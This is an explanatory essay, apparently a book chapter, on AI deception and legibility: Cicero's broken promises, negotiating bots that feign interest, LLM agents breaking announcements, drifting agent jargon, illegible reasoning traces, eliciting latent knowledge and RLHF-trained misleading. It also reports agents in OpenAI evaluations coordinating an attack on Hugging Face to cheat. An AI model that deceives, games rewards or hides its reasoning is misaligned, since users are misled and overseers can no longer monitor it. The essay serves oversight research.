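| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% | |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 7.1% |

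By this count, Cicero broke its word less often than people did, but people suspected it twice as often as they suspected each other. The first finding is rather weak because the detector was unreliable at identifying deception. Experts checked 4,792 messages and found 28 in which the sender had deceived the recipient. The detector caught 20 of these and raised 19 false alarms (precision 0.51, recall 0.71).

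If the detector made the same errors with everyone, correcting for them would lower all the rates by about 28%, and Cicero's would still be lower than people's. But people and Cicero write differently, and the published precision covers all senders together. If 80% of the alarms about Cicero were correct and only 40% of those about people, the corrected shares would be almost equal. The detector also looks only for specific moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that people often lie about relationships, for example by agreeing to an alliance they don't want, and it can't detect those lies, which would make people look more honest than they were.

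The comparison also depends on whether deception is measured per message or per seat. Cicero was less deceptive per message, but it sent about 205 messages per seat, compared with 107 for a person, and many messages contain no promise. Per seat, Cicero had 1.3 detected broken commitments per game and people had 1.4, a difference that a person playing with it would hardly have noticed.

A person or a program can break a commitment without having lied when making it. Experts reviewed 1,611 messages from people and identified 16 as deceptive, but the senders had marked 13 of those as not being lies. In one case, a player agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. Cicero's design also allowed statements that may be honest when sent but that the speaker never corrects. Wongkamjan and colleagues still treat such cases as deception, because the listener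 ends up with a false belief and acts on it. The stricter definition requires the false belief to serve a goal, and the orders alone aren't enough to decide whether a message meets it.

Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded Cicero's planned orders, which could help, but they used them to measure persuasion. They compared promises only with the final orders of the turn.

People were poor at spotting each other's lies. They marked 45 of their own messages to other people as lies, and the recipients spotted five. Recipients suspected 7.1% of messages from people, so guessing at random at that rate would have caught about three. Their greater distrust of Cicero is therefore weak evidence that it lied. They may have distrusted it because they recognised it as a program, which they got better at as each game went on. People also lied to Cicero more often, marking about 5% of their messages to it as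 lies, compared with 2% of their messages to each other. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

Cicero's English contributed little to its victories. When Cicero suggested a move that a person had not planned, the person adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when another person made the suggestion. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero in which three of the seven could send messages. Those three did not do significantly better with normal English than with random messages from old games. The most useful kind of message added 0.2 supply centres, while starting as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

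### Offers that look too good

Part of Cicero's planner can also work for the listener. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used its score estimates to flag suspicious proposals. Suppose Italy asks France to move an army away from the border and promises to attack Germany in return. The method calculates three differences:

- bait = France's score if it accepts and Italy keeps the promise − France's score if it refuses and Italy still does what it promised
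- switch = France's score if it accepts and Italy keeps the promise − France's score if it accepts and Italy betrays it
- edge = Italy's score if France accepts and Italy betrays it − Italy's score if France refuses and Italy makes the same hostile move

In an invented example, accepting would raise France's expected score from 0.20 to 0.25 if Italy is honest, but leave France with 0.15 if it isn't. The bait is then 0.05 and the switch is 0.10. If France's acceptance would raise a treacherous Italy's score from 0.16 to 0.22, the edge is 0.06. A small neural network uses these numbers and the wording of the message to determine whether to raise an alarm.

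The researchers tested the new method on 1,000 messages from games between people. The senders had marked 80 of these messages as lies. The method flagged 20 messages and was right about 19, which gives a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.24. Llama 3.1, a small 2024 language model from Meta, caught 55% of the lies when asked directly, but it flagged nearly half of all messages, and fewer than 10% of those were lies. A current model might do much better. On Meta's larger collection of games, which includes Cicero's, the new method's precision fell to 0.73. Its recall there is unknown because nobody had labelled the lies.

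Most of the lies it missed contained no explicit proposal that it could turn into moves. In its one false alarm, Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word. The three numbers measure whether a player would gain by lying, so they can't by themselves distinguish a liar from an honest player who resists temptation. They can still help someone decide how much to risk on a promise. The researchers want the alarm to make people stop and think, but have not yet tested it with live players.

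### What later agents say and do

Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards, and it could play only Diplomacy. General-purpose language models can now play the full game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tracked the promises that several of them made while playing as France, with eight games per model. One language model picked out the promises, and another checked them against the next orders. The players broke promises of support or joint attack most often. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the lowest betrayal rate, and Kimi-K2, a smaller but more competitive model, had the highest. Overall, betrayal rates had no clear link to model size. They are percentages of promises, so they aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a percentage of messages.

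Cicero had a separate planner, which gave its language model a definite plan to report. A general-purpose model can write the plan, the promise and the action itself, and nothing forces the promise to follow the plan. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested such models in one-round games in which each player publicly announces an action and then privately chooses one. Because the payoffs are fully specified, the researchers could list every opportunity to break a promise and work out who would benefit. They conclude that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest.

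Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, collected the kind of evidence that was missing from the argument about Cicero and England. In their games, three leading models wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted, over ten rounds. When a model's action differed from its announcement, its private plan usually showed that it had intended this before the announcement, rather than changing its mind afterwards. In the conditions with the most deception, this was true of more than 90% of the broken announcements.

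A model could be perfectly honest in one of the six games and break nearly all its announcements in another, so a single honesty score would mean little. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding, and the resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Someone who had learned to trust one model's announcements could therefore be badly misled by another model using the same words.

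An agent's words can also leave out most of what it does without contradicting its actions. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, simulated a trading firm in which a manager reviewed two traders and divided 2.0 units of capital between them. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, played every role. When the firm's founder attached consequences to poor performance, the average gap between the traders' shares rose from 0.55 to 0.85, although much of the increase came from one of the five pressure levels. The manager explicitly threatened to take capital away in only 0.3% of its messages.

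In 224 reviews, the manager clearly praised or criticised a trader and also changed that trader's capital. Only 29 of these reviews were critical, and 24 of those came with a cut. Praise was a much less reliable sign of how the capital changed. Of the 90 reviews that came with a cut, 66 praised the trader. The researchers identified tone with word lists that they had not checked against human judgement, and they don't claim that the manager meant to hide anything. They recommend monitoring where such an agent moves money as well as what it writes.

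## Machine English that drifts: negotiating bots, simulated towns and reasoning models

Cicero learned to negotiate by imitating people, so its words mostly kept their usual meanings. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built earlier negotiating agents at the same company, Meta, which was then called Facebook. Those agents learned partly by reward, and the researchers had to make a deliberate effort to keep them writing English.

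### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

Two players see the same five to seven objects, a mix of books, hats and balls, and have to agree on who gets what. Each player has private values for the objects, which add up to 10 points, and the two can never both score 10. If they fail to agree, or report different deals at the end, both get nothing. Lewis and colleagues paid online workers to play and collected 5,808 conversations.

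The first agent learned to imitate these conversations by predicting each next word from its own values and everything said so far. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The researchers therefore let a copy practise against another agent and adjusted it according to its score. After each practice conversation, every word the learner had written received a credit:

credit for a word = 0.95^(words left in the conversation) × (final score − average score so far)

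A positive credit makes the agent more likely to choose that word in a similar position, and a negative credit makes it less likely. If a conversation scored 8 when the average was 6, a word ten places from the end gets a credit of 0.95¹⁰ × 2, or about 1.2. All the learner's words in one conversation get credits with the same sign, so a false statement in a conversation that scored above average becomes more likely, as do the learner's other words in it.

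When Lewis and colleagues updated both agents this way, their language diverged from human language. The score doesn't require English, so if one agent starts to use a word oddly and the other learns to respond, both can score well, and the odd usage becomes a habit.

The researchers kept the language closer to English in two ways. They stopped training the practice partner after the imitation stage, so the learner had to write messages that a model of human bargaining could respond to. They also trained the learner on the human conversations for one update after every four reward updates, much as Lazaridou and Baroni's picture game alternated with ordinary image labelling.

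This largely worked. The learner's perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. A planning method changed the agent's messages more. Before each turn, the planner drafted ten messages, simulated five continuations of each and sent the draft with the best average score. The researchers also had each agent rank 2,083 human messages. The message a person had really sent ranked 522nd on average for the imitator, 518th after reward training and 860th after planning was added. Lewis and colleagues point out that diverging from human messages in this way may reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English.

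| Agent | Score against the imitator (agent, partner) | Score against people (agent, person) | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4, 5.5 | 4.7, 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reward training | 7.1, 4.2 | 4.3, 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3, 5.1 | 5.2, 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3, 4.2 | 4.6, 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent learned which words worked on its fixed partner, which imitated people, but real people reacted differently. The agent often rephrased the same demand turn after turn until the partner gave in, while many people preferred to walk away with nothing.

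### Feigned interest and "I agree"

In one published conversation, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing to it. It first offered the person the ball in exchange for everything else. The person refused, saying that the ball wouldn't bring them anything, although it was worth 2 points to them. The agent then asked for only the hats. The person accepted, and the agent scored the maximum of 10 points to the person's 6.

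Lewis and colleagues found many cases where an agent showed interest in something worthless and later "compromised" by giving it up. They write that the agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to, and note that deceit requires hypothesising what another agent believes. It is harder to support the idea that these agents did so, because no part of the agent explicitly represented the person's beliefs. The planner only simulated what people tended to write next, and a large opening demand may have led to good deals in those simulations.

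The tactic could still be deceptive if it raised the agent's score by giving people a false belief. The opening offer contained no false statement, but it implied that the books mattered to the agent. We can't tell from one transcript whether the person believed this or whether it helped the agent. The person might have accepted "hats for me, the rest for you" if the agent had opened with it. Running the same negotiations with and without the first demand would give a better answer.

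The agent that combined reward training with planning also changed what some English phrases meant. It often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent's simulations predicted an offer starting with "I agree" would probably succeed, because in the human conversations the phrase usually came near the end and the other person rarely went on bargaining afterwards.

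This is language drift, in which words move away from their ordinary meanings as agents train or work on a task together. Drift can produce garbled text, which is easy to notice. It can also change what a phrase means to the listener while leaving the grammar and vocabulary intact. "I agree" would pass a check for fluent English even if its meaning had drifted, and it might pass a check against human conversations, since people write it often.

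The press focused on the garbled text. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) recounts that news stories claimed Facebook had shut down an AI in a panic because it had invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, spent considerable effort correcting them. The researchers had changed a training setup because they wanted agents that could bargain with people, and their paper mentions the divergence only to explain why they held one agent fixed during training. The feigned interest, which appeared in readable English, was arguably the more important discovery for anyone who has to rely on a machine's messages.

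### Ordinary words with local meanings

Agents can give English words new meanings without further training. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an experiment, run with Henry Price, in which groups of ten agents played a guessing game and named six objects that had no distinguishing features. Baronchelli says agents running on Qwen, a language model from China, used labels such as "red" and "green", although nobody had given them any information about colour.

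The researchers then repeated the game with 20 new groups. By the last 20 rounds, two members of the same group agreed on an object's label in 63% of cases, so their conventions were still incomplete. Members of different groups agreed in only 16% of cases, even when the researchers matched up the groups' objects to maximise agreement. Someone reading the messages would naturally think that the objects had colours, and even someone who had learned one group's code would misread another's.

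A less obvious example comes from a simulated town where agents called a claim a "clean null" if a proper test of it had shown no effect. One agent then made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a grading tool. Baronchelli points out that a reader would need to know what counted as a proper test in that tool.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the claims in the town are true. An outside reader assumes that the tool runs a proper test that detects 90% of true effects, but it runs a quick check that detects only 40%. Neither test reports an effect where there is none. After seeing CLEAN_NULL, the outsider thinks the claim has about a 4% chance of being true, while an agent that knows the tool would put it at about 20%. The outsider may understand the phrase and still be far too confident that there is no effect.

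One possible remedy is to treat the agents' English as a foreign language and apply the 2017 translator's method. That method starts from how often a speaker sends a message in each situation, so it would work just as well if the message were "clean null" instead of a vector. But someone has to record the situations as well as the words, and a town in which agents talk for weeks about tools, votes and each other has no tidy list of situations like the cells of a driving game.

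### Ten agents to a town

"Clean null" was one of many expressions that agents coined in Emergence World, a simulation built by the New York company Emergence. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergence World* that most tests of AI agents resemble exams that last minutes or hours, but companies may leave agents running for weeks. They built simulated towns to see what agents do over longer periods. The findings about language appeared in *Emergence World 2*, the company's September 2026 report on its second experiment.

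*AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) describes eight towns of ten agents each, which ran under the same rules for up to 16 days. Seven towns each used a different language model, and the eighth used a mixture. The agents had more than 120 tools, New York's weather and real news. According to SmarterArticles, they also had memories, votes, a currency and a reputation system, so they had plenty of reasons to talk about trust. Nobody told them to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

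The researchers counted how often some of these expressions appeared:

| Expression | Where it appeared | Meaning among the agents | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The ledger remembers" | First used by a Mistral agent | Your past actions will count against you | About 5,000 |
| "Cold read" | Mixed town | A check by someone with no stake in the result | 1,472 |
| "Name-first" | Claude town | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting your name to it | 1,065 |
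| "Clean null" | GPT town | A verified absence, treated as evidence | 863 |

They also estimated the share of messages that people couldn't understand. Within days, it approached 55% in the Gemini town and 50% in the GPT town, and it passed 40% in the Claude town. It reached 20% in the DeepSeek town but almost always stayed below 5% in the Qwen and Mistral towns. The Grok town collapsed on the fourth day.

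Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London, read some of the transcripts for the Guardian. SmarterArticles quotes Thorne comparing them to *Finnegans Wake* and Flann O'Brien, and noting a mixture of "poetic language, technical language and standard metaphor". The description seems fair. One Claude agent, for example, wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", meaning that three independent reviewers had checked the document and it had held up.

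### Why "secret language" is too strong

Some of the agents' messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and others used technical terms that didn't clearly refer to anything. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) is typical of the headlines, and the headline on Fernández de Lis's article attributes a motive to the agents. The evidence supports neither description. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, objects that nobody has shown the agents inventing an entirely new language or deliberately hiding their conversations.

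SmarterArticles goes further and argues that the odd sentences are dense English whose parts a reader can recover. This explanation works well for the three "cold hands", since agents elsewhere used "cold read" for an independent check. It works less well for a DeepSeek agent's remark that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage can mean a charge for holding on to money, and "ghosted" is ordinary slang for being ignored, but these definitions don't explain what the valve is. Fernández de Lis lists the remark among the phrases that Emergence's own researchers couldn't interpret. It may have had a precise meaning in the town or been partly nonsense.

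The way language models write may also cause some of the difficulty, even when they have no private vocabulary. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) compared AI conversations with paraphrases of them and found that leading models overuse, to varying degrees, several constructions known to slow readers down. These include rare word sequences, nouns used as verbs and inanimate subjects. A ledger that remembers and a paper that eats hands are both inanimate subjects. An Emergence reviewer could have been struggling with a convention, a tiring style or both, and the percentages don't distinguish between these causes.

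There is no human baseline for those percentages either. An outsider reading two weeks of project messages between ten engineers would also find much of it baffling. Emergence ran each town only once, so the large differences between models could partly reflect what happened to come up in each town. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for studying how groups of agents develop ways of communicating. Repeated experiments on such a platform could show which differences are reliable.

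The count has a more serious gap for someone relying on the English. It includes messages that people knew they couldn't understand, but not those they misunderstood without noticing, which can leave readers with a false belief and no warning. The Mistral and Qwen towns had the lowest scores, but this doesn't show that people understood their messages correctly. The most repeated expression, "the ledger remembers", may have been coined by an agent in the Mistral town, and Qwen agents used "red" for objects without a colour in Baronchelli's guessing game.

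### How an expression spreads

Shared expressions can arise without a plan. Baronchelli helped show this in 2006 with a computer model in which simple agents met in pairs, proposed names for things and learned from each encounter. One name could eventually replace the others, even though no agent could see the whole group. In 2015, Baronchelli and Damon Centola ran an experiment in which pairs of people named a face and earned a reward when their names matched. One name spread to everybody in groups where anyone could be paired with anyone else, but several local names could persist where people could be paired with only some of the others.

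The later study with Price tracked new names through 2,557,395 messages from 44,845 agents or accounts. The messages came from eight simulated towns, apparently Emergence's, along with 40 grid worlds and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Most names never caught on. Agents were more likely to adopt a name they had seen more often, and adoption was highest near the agent that coined it. Shorter names did better in the towns and on Moltbook. This looks much more like ordinary slang than an attempt to exclude people, though Baronchelli also found a burst of new names when agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation.

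Names that spread through a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals. Once a town had voted to register a tool, any agent could call it by name. Agents built 50 such tools, 29 of which were each used by at least eight of a town's ten agents. A tool's name was also the command that ran it, so an observer could learn what the name meant by looking at what the tool did.

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents running in OpenAI evaluations exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Some of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, hoping to cheat an evaluation. The independent evaluator METR investigated the incident with Redwood, another research group. Drawing on their findings, Baronchelli notes that agents used HOLD and VETO to try to pause or block actions on shared infrastructure. An outsider might read HOLD as a suggestion,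 but other agents could take it as an instruction to stop. These conventions helped the agents organise the attack, but did not cause it.

Baronchelli sensibly advises reading agents' words alongside their actions, but actions can distinguish two meanings only if those meanings lead to different actions. If every agent stops work after either HOLD or VETO, a reader can't tell from the record whether the two words mean the same thing. The practised listener in the lever game had the same limitation, since "few" could stand for either of two shapes that called for the same lever.

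### Notes with only one reader

The same network writes and reads a reasoning model's chain of thought, so when developers train the model by rewarding correct final answers, they change both writing and reading together. Facebook's two negotiating bots stopped writing like people under a similar arrangement. If the model uses a word in an unusual way and can still make use of it a few lines later, the reward does not push the word back toward its dictionary meaning. The model starts with strong habits learned from human text, but long training can weaken them.

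*Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes a report by a developer, apparently Anthropic, that sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across a model's training. In a few training environments, the model's reasoning became illegible over long runs, with invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. It typically switched back to readable language shortly before using a tool or replying to a person. This suggests that the model could still write for other readers when necessary, so a readable reply is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was readable too.

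The review itself depended on a kind of translation. Two Claude models summarised the transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour, and researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. With hundreds of thousands of transcripts, there was no obvious alternative. But a summariser may replace unfamiliar jargon with a plausible English phrase, and a researcher who reads only the summary can't tell which phrases are guesses. A summary that quoted unfamiliar words unchanged would be less pleasant to read but easier to check.

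Baronchelli cites a 2025 research agenda that classes linguistic drift as a type of "encoded reasoning", separate from neuralese, where the model reasons in vectors and there are no words to interpret. The distinction matters in practice because a model whose language has drifted still writes down the intermediate result, and a careful reader might work out from many examples what the words have come to mean.

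A researcher could also adapt the 2017 remedy into a test by stopping a model partway through a problem and giving its notes to a separate model whose training is fixed. If the second model continues correctly from ordinary notes but fails on these, the first model has probably come to rely on meanings of its own. Success would be harder to interpret, because the second model might solve the problem without using the notes, or might have learned the same odd vocabulary from similar training. Running the second model without the notes would help check the first possibility.

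### Astra and the number of steps between words

The argument about OpenAI's Astra model in September 2026 was about how much a model writes down. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported on September 1 that Astra used recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. Hashim writes that the outlet's source was an anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development".

Depth is the number of steps a model can carry out in sequence before it produces a word. An ordinary model with 60 layers has 60 steps. If it runs 20 of those layers three times, it has 40 + 3 × 20 = 100 steps without storing any more numbers. This is commercially attractive because a smaller, cheaper model can do work that would otherwise need a larger one.

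By the same arithmetic, a deeper model can leave more intermediate results unwritten, so its notes may show a reader less of the calculation. Suppose a calculation needs 6,000 steps in strict sequence. Each written word lets the model start another pass through its layers, so at 60 steps per word it has to write at least 100 words along the way. At 100 steps per word, it can manage with 60. The real relation between depth and word count is looser, because models write many words they don't strictly need.

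The report caused immediate alarm. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if it was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which had imagined a similar change in *AI 2027*, responded with an expletive. Many safety researchers had come to depend on readable reasoning. In a 2025 paper, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere had called it a "unique" but "fragile" opportunity and urged developers to study how to preserve it. Some people also argued that OpenAI could have stopped the Hugging Face attack much sooner by monitoring the agents' reasoning more closely.

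Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the use of recurrence, but replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That limits the change, because in the simple arithmetic above, doubling the depth at most halves the number of words a sequential calculation requires. On this evidence, Astra is a long way from the wordless reasoning in *AI 2027*.

But the figure doesn't measure whether the words in those notes keep their ordinary meanings, since a shallow model can write pages of private jargon and a deeper one could write fewer notes in good English. To judge whether Astra's reasoning is legible, outsiders would need a figure for depth and tests of what readers understand from the reasoning. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post.

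Some critics think that no company should trade readable reasoning for performance at all, because the first small step makes later ones easier to justify. This objection applies whatever the figures for Astra are. A factor of two is modest, but competitors could match it and then double the depth again. If developers do intend to stop at some depth, publishing the depth of each new model would at least let others see whether they have.

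### Sending vectors instead of text

Language models normally communicate in text, even with each other. They can skip the text if one model's activation goes directly into another, but different models use different internal formats, so a third network usually has to convert between them. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tried this with four small models. The first model received a question, and the converter turned an activation from that model's middle layers into the second model's format. The second model received only the prompt "Answer:". Partway through its layers, the converted activation replaced the one at the end of that prompt, and the remaining layers processed it as if it were the model's own.

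Tested on its own, the converter produced output closest to the second model's activation for the correct question 45–50% of the time in three pairs of models, when guessing among the 20 test questions would give 5%. It did no better than chance with a fourth pair, whose receiving model had a different architecture. The effect on the second model's text was much weaker. In one pair, the text most closely resembled the right question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the vector came from a wrong question. The two other pairs tested had no successes. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the experiment transferred a "vehicle", a pattern with some effect on the output, and does not claim that it transferred meaning.

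These were small models that had never trained together, so the results are weak evidence of how well purpose-built systems can do. The agents in the July 2026 study that Scribner cites were faster and more accurate when they exchanged vectors. But reading the receiver's English is a poor way to monitor what the sender passed on, because a converted vector could closely match the right internal state and still leave almost no trace in the next 25 tokens (short pieces of text) that the second model wrote.

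## A thought experiment: the AI that reports what people would believe

People can usually train a translator only if they can tell right answers from wrong ones. Cicero's developers could compare its messages with its planned orders, and Levy and colleagues could compare their translations with photo captions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, asked what happens when people train a translator on answers they can check and then rely on it for answers they can't. Latent knowledge is information a model has computed but doesn't show in its ordinary output.

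### A diamond in a vault

An AI protects a diamond by controlling a building full of sensors and machinery. It considers many sequences of actions, and a component called the predictor predicts what the security camera will show after each one. A model trained on human judgements rates the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the sequence whose video is rated highest. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can judge them only by the video.

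The video can look good even if the diamond isn't safe. One sequence of actions might swap the diamond for a fake, and another might feed the camera an old recording. The owners could install more cameras, but their own AI would keep searching for plans that look good on all of them.

The predictor can forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft only if its calculation includes the tampering, so in that sense it "knows" about the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second component that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The predictor is the speaker, the reporter is the translator, and the owner is the listener.

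The owners train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also be right about harder ones. Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. Suppose the predictor stores what is at each point in space, while people think in broader terms, such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and picks the human description that fits. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video alone.

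| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | An obvious photograph | No | No | Yes |
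| A thief feeds the camera a perfect fake and takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

Both reporters answer the first three cases correctly, so a training score based on those cases can't distinguish them. Their answers differ only on the perfect fake, which nobody can label reliably. If someone labelled that case from the video, the label would be "yes" and training would favour the human simulator.

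The human simulator's false "yes" is not deception in itself, because training did not reward it. But the vault's AI keeps whichever plan people approve. When a human simulator answers people's questions, a plan that fools them scores as well as one that protects the diamond and may be easier to find, so their false belief then serves the system's goal.

### Trying to favour the direct translator

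Christiano and colleagues tested training methods by reasoning about them rather than running experiments. They proposed a method, looked for a plausible situation in which it would still produce a human simulator, and rejected the method if they found one.

The first proposal was to train the reporter on harder cases. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool others who watch the video, and then label the case truthfully. A reporter that imitated the watchers would get these cases wrong. But the operator can use only tricks that a person could think of. If the camera has a hundred flaws that people could discover, a reporter could simulate an unusually diligent watcher who checks for all of them. That reporter would pass the training but still miss an attack that relied on physics no person understands.

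Other proposals add a penalty that depends on how the reporter computes its answers:

total = errors on checked questions + penalty

Since both reporters answer the checked questions correctly, training would keep whichever has the smaller penalty.

Penalising complexity could work in early tests and fail as the AI improves. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the vault, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's terms to human ones, but that dictionary grows with the predictor. Suppose a model of human reasoning takes 1,000 pages to write down. The dictionary for a simple predictor might take 200 pages, so the penalty would select the direct translator. If the predictor tracked individual atoms, the dictionary might take 5,000 pages, and the penalty would select the human simulator because it is shorter.

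A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so a direct translator can look up the result, while a human simulator has to infer from the video what a human would conclude. But if the training cases are easy to reason about, that inference takes a fixed and fairly small amount of computing time, whereas looking things up in an enormous predictor may be slow. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever choice of training cases would preserve the direct translator's advantage.

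A variant penalises reporters for waiting until late in the predictor's calculation. The theft comes before the video that hides it, so a direct translator should be able to answer sooner. This fails if a careful robber tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera has been tampered with, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether it will be. A reporter that stops as soon as it is certain that either the diamond is safe or people will think it is therefore answers earlier than an honest one.

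The owners could also compare answers across cases. If two break-ins are almost identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a human simulator will report tampering in that one and deny it in the other. This inconsistency would expose the simulator, unless it learned to produce answers that looked consistent to people. Christiano and colleagues suspect that it could learn this, though they say their argument is far from conclusive.

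Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this reasoning into theorems. They call an answer honest if it is the one the agent itself considers most probable. Their evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess, like an engineer who labels programs as correct or faulty. They proved two results:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and those mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every agent that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions simulates the evaluator.
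- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method with no preference among equally capable agents may produce the simulator.

The theorem shows only that this "may" happen and gives no probability. A method that always picked the honest agent by luck would look just like one that solved the problem. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine how an agent reaches its answers, as the penalties above do.

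### Concepts without a human equivalent

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Christiano and colleagues consider what happens when the variables differ, which they call ontology mismatch. A predictor might represent the world only as atoms and have nothing that corresponds to "diamond". Or it might forecast society from patterns that don't include individual people. They worry most about a messier case, in which the concepts a network uses have no short explanation.

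Even a perfectly honest reporter has to decide how human words apply. Suppose someone asks whether a chair is the same one they sat on a minute ago, and the AI represents the chair as constantly changing physical fields. Nothing in its model stays exactly the same from one moment to the next, but "yes" is still the right answer if nobody has touched the chair. If someone has swapped it for an identical copy, "yes" is wrong, even though the room looks exactly as it did. The person wants to know *why* the chair looks the same, so the answer has to reflect the reason.

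The choice is harder when the human concept is mistaken. Imagine an AI that knows about viruses and a questioner who believes that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the questioner asks whether miasma was present. "No" suggests that there was nothing infectious in the room. "Yes" leaves a false theory in place but correctly implies that the illnesses have a common natural cause. Christiano and colleagues prefer "yes", unless somebody poisoned the guests, because then the usual cause is missing. But "yes", like the false word in the lever game, is useful for some decisions and misleading for others, so the best answer probably depends on what the questioner does next. It would help them guess who else might fall ill, but it might also persuade them to air the room instead of washing their hands.

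Christiano and colleagues avoid most such cases by asking for correct answers only to "narrow" questions, whose answers would be obvious to anyone who understood what had happened. If an AI assembles a strawberry from atoms, people may disagree about whether it is really a strawberry, but they can agree that it didn't grow on a plant. Christiano and colleagues think narrow questions may be enough for safety, because by the time it is unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong.

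### Training on human approval

The vault is imaginary, but developers do train language models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to imitate the ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model more accurate or only more convincing.

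In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run them. The researchers used 250 questions for each task and didn't tell the evaluators whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

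They tried two reward models for reading. The "general" one was trained on comparisons of chatbots' answers made by visitors to a public website, and the "task-specific" one on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. For programming, a program was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
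|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the wrong answers had become more persuasive. The reading model already invented evidence before RLHF, but some of it was nonsense. Afterwards it produced convincing quotations and statistics. The programs also became harder to read. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

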